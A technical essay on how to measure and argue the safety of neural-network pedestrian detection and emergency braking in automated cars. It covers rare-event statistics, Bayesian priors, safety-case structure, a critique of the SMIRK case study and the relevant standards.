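After 3,000 clean encounters, the bound is 1 in 1,000. The same rule applies to hours, so showing that a rate is below one per million hours takes 3 million hours without a harmful event. A thousand test cars, each driving eight hours a day, would need just over a year. One harmful event raises the requirement to 4.7 million hours, and two raise it to 6.3 million. A car whose true rate is half the limit would probably fail this test, because it has only a 22% chance of driving 3 million hours without an event.

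Kalra and Paddock (2016) made this calculation for fatal crashes in their RAND report *Driving to Safety*. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so an automated fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years. A target 100 times stricter would require 27.5 billion miles.

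Showing that a mechanism reduces the rate takes more events still. If cars with and without the mechanism drive equally far and it halves the rate, a third of all harmful events will involve cars that have it. If it does nothing, the expected share is a half. Let s be the share under the hoped-for effect. For an 80% chance of detecting that effect in a two-sided test at the 5% level, the total number of events must be about

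D = (1.96 · √(0.5 · 0.5) + 0.84 · √(s · (1 − s)))² / (0.5 − s)²

With s = 1/3, this gives about 70 events, roughly 47 without the mechanism and 23 with it. At one event per million hours without the mechanism, each group of cars would have to drive 47 million hours. Testing a mechanism that prevents only a fifth of the events would take about 630 events, nine times as many.

Running each simulated scenario twice, with and without the mechanism, is far more efficient. Suppose the mechanism prevents half of all collisions and causes none. Six prevented collisions and no new ones would be unlikely to happen by chance (p = 0.03). To have a better than 80% chance of seeing at least six prevented, engineers need about 15 scenarios that end in a collision without the mechanism. But the result applies only to the simulator, so they need separate evidence that the real car behaves the same way.

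### Testing rare cases more often

The 3,000 encounters in the braking example would take 3 million hours to occur on the road, but testers can stage them on a track or in a simulator. They can also stage difficult encounters more often than they occur on the road, then correct for this with the weighted sum that O'Brien and colleagues used for their robot.

Suppose pedestrians wear reflective strips in 1% of encounters, and the detector misses 10% of these pedestrians but only 0.01% of everyone else. Its overall miss rate is about 1.1 in 1,000. A random sample of 2,000 encounters would contain about 20 people with strips and two misses, too few for a useful estimate. If the testers instead stage 500 encounters with strips and 1,500 without, they can expect about 50 misses. Weighting the two groups by how often they occur in practice then gives an estimate as precise as one from a random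 sample of about 13,000 encounters.

The calculation assumes that the 1% is right and that the staged pedestrians resemble real ones. If people wear strips in 3% of encounters, the true miss rate is 3.1 in 1,000, and more staged tests will not reveal the mistake. Willers and colleagues also point out that a test result carries over to the road only if the test data come from the same distribution as the data the car will meet, so deliberately adding rare scenes can distort the estimate. Weighting fixes this for conditions that the testers have named. Willers and colleagues see no substitute for randomly collected road data when it comes to problems that nobody has thought of, since these turn up there by chance.

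### Counting evidence from development

Bayesian statistics can combine the results of a detector's final test with what engineers already knew about it, such as how they trained it and what they had proved about it. The usual method requires a complete prior distribution, meaning a probability for every possible failure rate. Zhao and colleagues warn that standard choices, such as a uniform distribution, can make the result dangerously optimistic when failures are rare. Their alternative, conservative Bayesian inference, needs only a partial statement, such as "we are 90% sure that the network fails on no more than 1 in 10,000 demands". It then considers every prior distribution that fits the statement and uses the one that gives the most pessimistic prediction.

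Let θ be the prior confidence that the failure probability is at most ε. After n demands without a failure, the worst-case probability of also passing the next t is the smallest value, over all p between ε and 1, of

R = [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ⁺ᵗ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ⁺ᵗ] / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

For ε = 1 in 10,000 and t = 1,000, the results are:

| Demands passed so far | 50% sure beforehand | 90% sure beforehand |
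|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 81% |
| 1,000 | 75% | 88% |
| 10,000 | 88% | 90% |

The more confident team reaches 88% with a tenth of the testing. The figure can't rise above 90.5%, no matter how long the system runs without a failure. That limit is the chance of passing 1,000 demands at a failure rate of exactly 1 in 10,000.

The saving is justified only if the prior statement is. Zhao and colleagues show how formal verification might provide that statement. If a verifier has proved that the network's output is constant in a small region around each tested input, and those regions cover all but a fraction ε of the input space, the error rate is at most ε. This assumes that inputs are evenly distributed, that the verifier has no bugs and that every input in a region deserves the same label. The assessor expresses any doubt about these assumptions through θ. Their example has only one input variable.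 For camera images, proofs cover only pictures that look identical to the tested ones, which would leave almost the whole input space uncovered. The prior for a pedestrian detector would therefore have to come mainly from expert judgement and experience with similar networks, which are much easier to dispute than a proof.

The published versions of the method also assume that the network doesn't change, that the mix of situations stays constant, and that demands are independent. Consecutive video frames violate the last assumption.

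### From a measurement to a safety case

A safety case connects such numbers with the decision to put a car on the road. It consists of a claim, evidence, and an argument that the evidence supports the claim. Engineers often draw it as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, which divides a goal into smaller goals until evidence supports each one. Cheng and colleagues drew one for their toolkit of network metrics. Its top goal is that the network functions correctly, assuming the hardware and software have no faults. Beneath it are goals for data preparation, training, testing and operation, with metrics such as scenario coverage as evidence. The diagram helps a team see which activity lacks evidence. But a test cannot refute the claim that the network "functions correctly", and without a threshold, 29% coverage would support its goal as well as 90%.

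A branch for the emergency brake could look like this, with invented figures:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | On unlit roads at up to 40 km/h, the car fails to react to a pedestrian because of an unflagged miss less than once per million hours |
| Argument | The rate is the number of encounters per hour multiplied by the share that end in an unflagged miss |
| Evidence on encounters | A fleet recorded 80 in 100,000 hours, so the 95% upper bound is 0.96 per 1,000 hours |
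| Evidence on misses | One unflagged miss in 5,000 independent test encounters, so the 95% upper bound is 0.95 per 1,000 encounters |
| Result | At most 0.91 per million hours |
| Assumption | The car always reacts in time to a detection or an alarm, which another branch must support |

Each bound has a 5% chance of being too low, so the result holds with at least 90% confidence rather than 95%. The margin is also thin, because a second miss would have raised the bound to 1.26 per 1,000 encounters, too high to support the branch's claim.

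#### A second argument, for trusting the evidence

The 90% accounts only for chance. The 5,000 encounters may still have involved the same 50 mannequins, the labels may have been wrong, or the team may have tested a different version of the network from the one in the car. A safety case therefore needs a second argument, often called a confidence argument, that the evidence can be trusted. According to Willers and colleagues, *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning for Highly Automated Driving Functions* (Burton and colleagues, 2019) borrows the idea of a contract from software design. The component guarantees a certain performance if stated assumptions hold, and the safety case has to support those assumptions too.

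For the evidence on misses, a reviewer would ask at least these questions:

- Did the test people and places also appear in the training data? Abrecht and colleagues point out that information leaks even from a test set that developers never see, if they keep receiving scores on it.
- Do simulated images resemble real ones to the network? Willers and colleagues warn that images can look realistic to a person while their pixel data differ enough to make the results meaningless.
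- Does the measurement match the claim? A miss in one frame isn't the same as a failure to react.

More test encounters from the same source don't remove these doubts. If the labels omit people in dark clothes, 50,000 encounters will be as misleading as 5,000.

A worked example from Salvi and colleagues shows how much can depend on one assumption. In their safety case for a car approaching a stopped vehicle, they multiply a miss rate of 0.23 by an encounter rate of 0.0022 and a crash probability of 1 to get 5.1 × 10⁻⁴. They leave the acceptable limit to the user and the verdict to a human expert. The encounter rate is per video frame, so at ten frames a second the result amounts to about 18 crashes an hour.

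This figure is so high because they cautiously assume that every missed vehicle leads to a crash. In their own description of the system, a crash requires 14 missed frames in a row: nine before the tracking software loses the vehicle and five more before a collision becomes inevitable. If misses in successive frames were independent, the probability of 14 in a row would be about one in a billion, and the same evidence would imply one crash in roughly 10 million hours. Neither assumption is realistic, because a single missed frame doesn't cause a crash and a detector that misses a vehicle in one frame will often miss it in the next. The expert can't judge this branch until someone measures how long the runs of misses last.

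### A complete example: SMIRK

A full safety case is long even for a simple system. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents one for the neural network in SMIRK, an emergency braking system that exists only in a simulator. SMIRK's operational design domain (ODD) is country roads in clear daylight at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. The safety case follows AMLAS, a procedure from the University of York that calls for 34 items of evidence and documentation.

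SMIRK's radar finds an object ahead, and a network decides whether the camera image shows a pedestrian. A monitor called a safety cage then rejects detections that look unlike the training data, so that the car doesn't brake for a traffic cone. Rejecting a detection cancels the braking, so a mistake by this monitor adds a missed pedestrian. These are the results on the final test images:

| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | With safety cage |
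|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The network alone failed the limit on false detections, but with the safety cage it met all four limits. The cage also increased misses within 50 metres almost 18-fold, but the result still passed because the 7% limit on misses was so generous. That limit follows from a 93% detection rate, which Borg and colleagues took from an example in the AMLAS guidance and then checked in their own tests. The system with the cage fails the requirement itself, which is stricter than the last limit in the table and allows two or more misses in only 1% of sequences.

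The average also hides large differences between groups of pedestrians. According to the published counts, the cage added 2,762 misses, all within 50 metres, and 2,546 of them were images of men. Men, women and children each make up about a third of the pedestrian images. If the same holds within 50 metres, the system missed about 9% of the images of men in that range, which is above the 7% limit. SMIRK is also required to recognise pedestrians whatever their appearance. Borg and colleagues examined children separately as the most difficult group, and children passed. The image counts also suggest that the test set shows just three simulated figures, one man, one woman and one child, so its 208,884 images are very weak evidence of how SMIRK would handle anyone else.

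In simulated driving, SMIRK braked in all 25 pedestrian scenarios and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres from the car. SMIRK never braked in the 13 scenarios with a ball, cube, cone or pyramid instead of a pedestrian. Even if those 13 had been a random sample, the result would have been compatible with needless braking in up to 21% of cases. Borg and colleagues chose the scenarios to cover every pair of conditions, not to represent traffic, so the results don't provide a collision rate or a false-braking rate.

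Borg and colleagues conclude that their evidence is sufficient for SMIRK's narrow operating conditions, but stress that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle. The figures for men and for repeated misses are reasons to doubt that conclusion even in the simulator. Readers can find these problems only because the team published its counts by group and distance. A company's safety case should include the same breakdown.

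### What standards ask for

Standards mostly call for an argument and supporting evidence, and let developers choose the acceptable failure rate. According to Abrecht and colleagues, ISO 21448 requires developers to validate that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable. It also requires them to monitor cars in the field to check their estimate of that risk and to find new risks. ISO/PAS 8800, the 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles, has separate clauses on assurance arguments and on measures during operation. It is due for revision, so a carmaker writing a safety case now should expect the requirements to change.

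UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, is built around the safety case and sets no numerical pass mark. ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), a technical report on AI and functional safety, gives guidance but no binding requirements, and ISO and IEC have worked on a follow-up specification, TS 22440. In a 2024 concept paper, the EU's aviation safety agency asks for "learning assurance", meaning evidence about a network's data, training and verification. The older industrial standard IEC 61508 does set numerical limits, and at its strictest level a protection system may fail on no more than 1 in 10,000 demands. A developer can adopt that figure as a target, but the standard doesn't supply a representative set of street scenes for testing whether a system meets it.

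Compliance with these documents is therefore weak evidence that a particular mechanism works. An assessor still has to examine the claim, the threshold and the data.

### When a result expires

Every measurement applies to one version of the system in one set of conditions. A change usually invalidates some parts of a safety case and leaves others intact, so the team can save work by recording which evidence depends on what:

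| Change | Evidence on encounters | Evidence on misses |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained network | Still valid | Repeat, together with the monitor |
| New camera or mounting position | Still valid | Repeat with images from the new camera |
| New country or type of road | Collect again | Repeat with local people, clothes and streets |
| Gradual change in traffic or fashion | Update from the fleet | Add new cases and repeat |
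| Ageing camera | Still valid | Repeat with images from aged cameras |

Retraining is the most frequent of these changes. Willers and colleagues expect carmakers to collect new data from the fleet, retrain and validate the network in a data centre, and send it to the cars. If a carmaker does this every three months and wants 3 million hours of driving for each version, it needs about 16,500 cars driving two hours a day. Even then, it finishes collecting the evidence for a version just as the next one replaces it. Frequent updates therefore depend on staged encounters and simulation, and each version needs fresh test data.

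Results for the old version can still count as prior evidence. Zhao and colleagues mention an extension of their method for cases where engineers replace a system with one they believe is better. Engineers need separate evidence for that belief, because the driving network that Terrosi and colleagues retrained became safer on its own but more dangerous when used with its monitor.

Slower changes need a trigger that the carmaker sets in advance. If the true rate is exactly at the limit of one harmful miss per million hours, the fleet has only about a 2% chance of four or more in its first million hours. The carmaker could commit to restricting the function as soon as the fourth occurs. Zhao and colleagues describe the same approach for a system that enters service before the evidence is complete. The operator accepts the remaining risk, limits where and how the system may run, and relaxes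 the limits as the record grows. For the emergency brake, the carmaker might claim night-time protection only on lit streets until it has recorded enough encounters on unlit ones.
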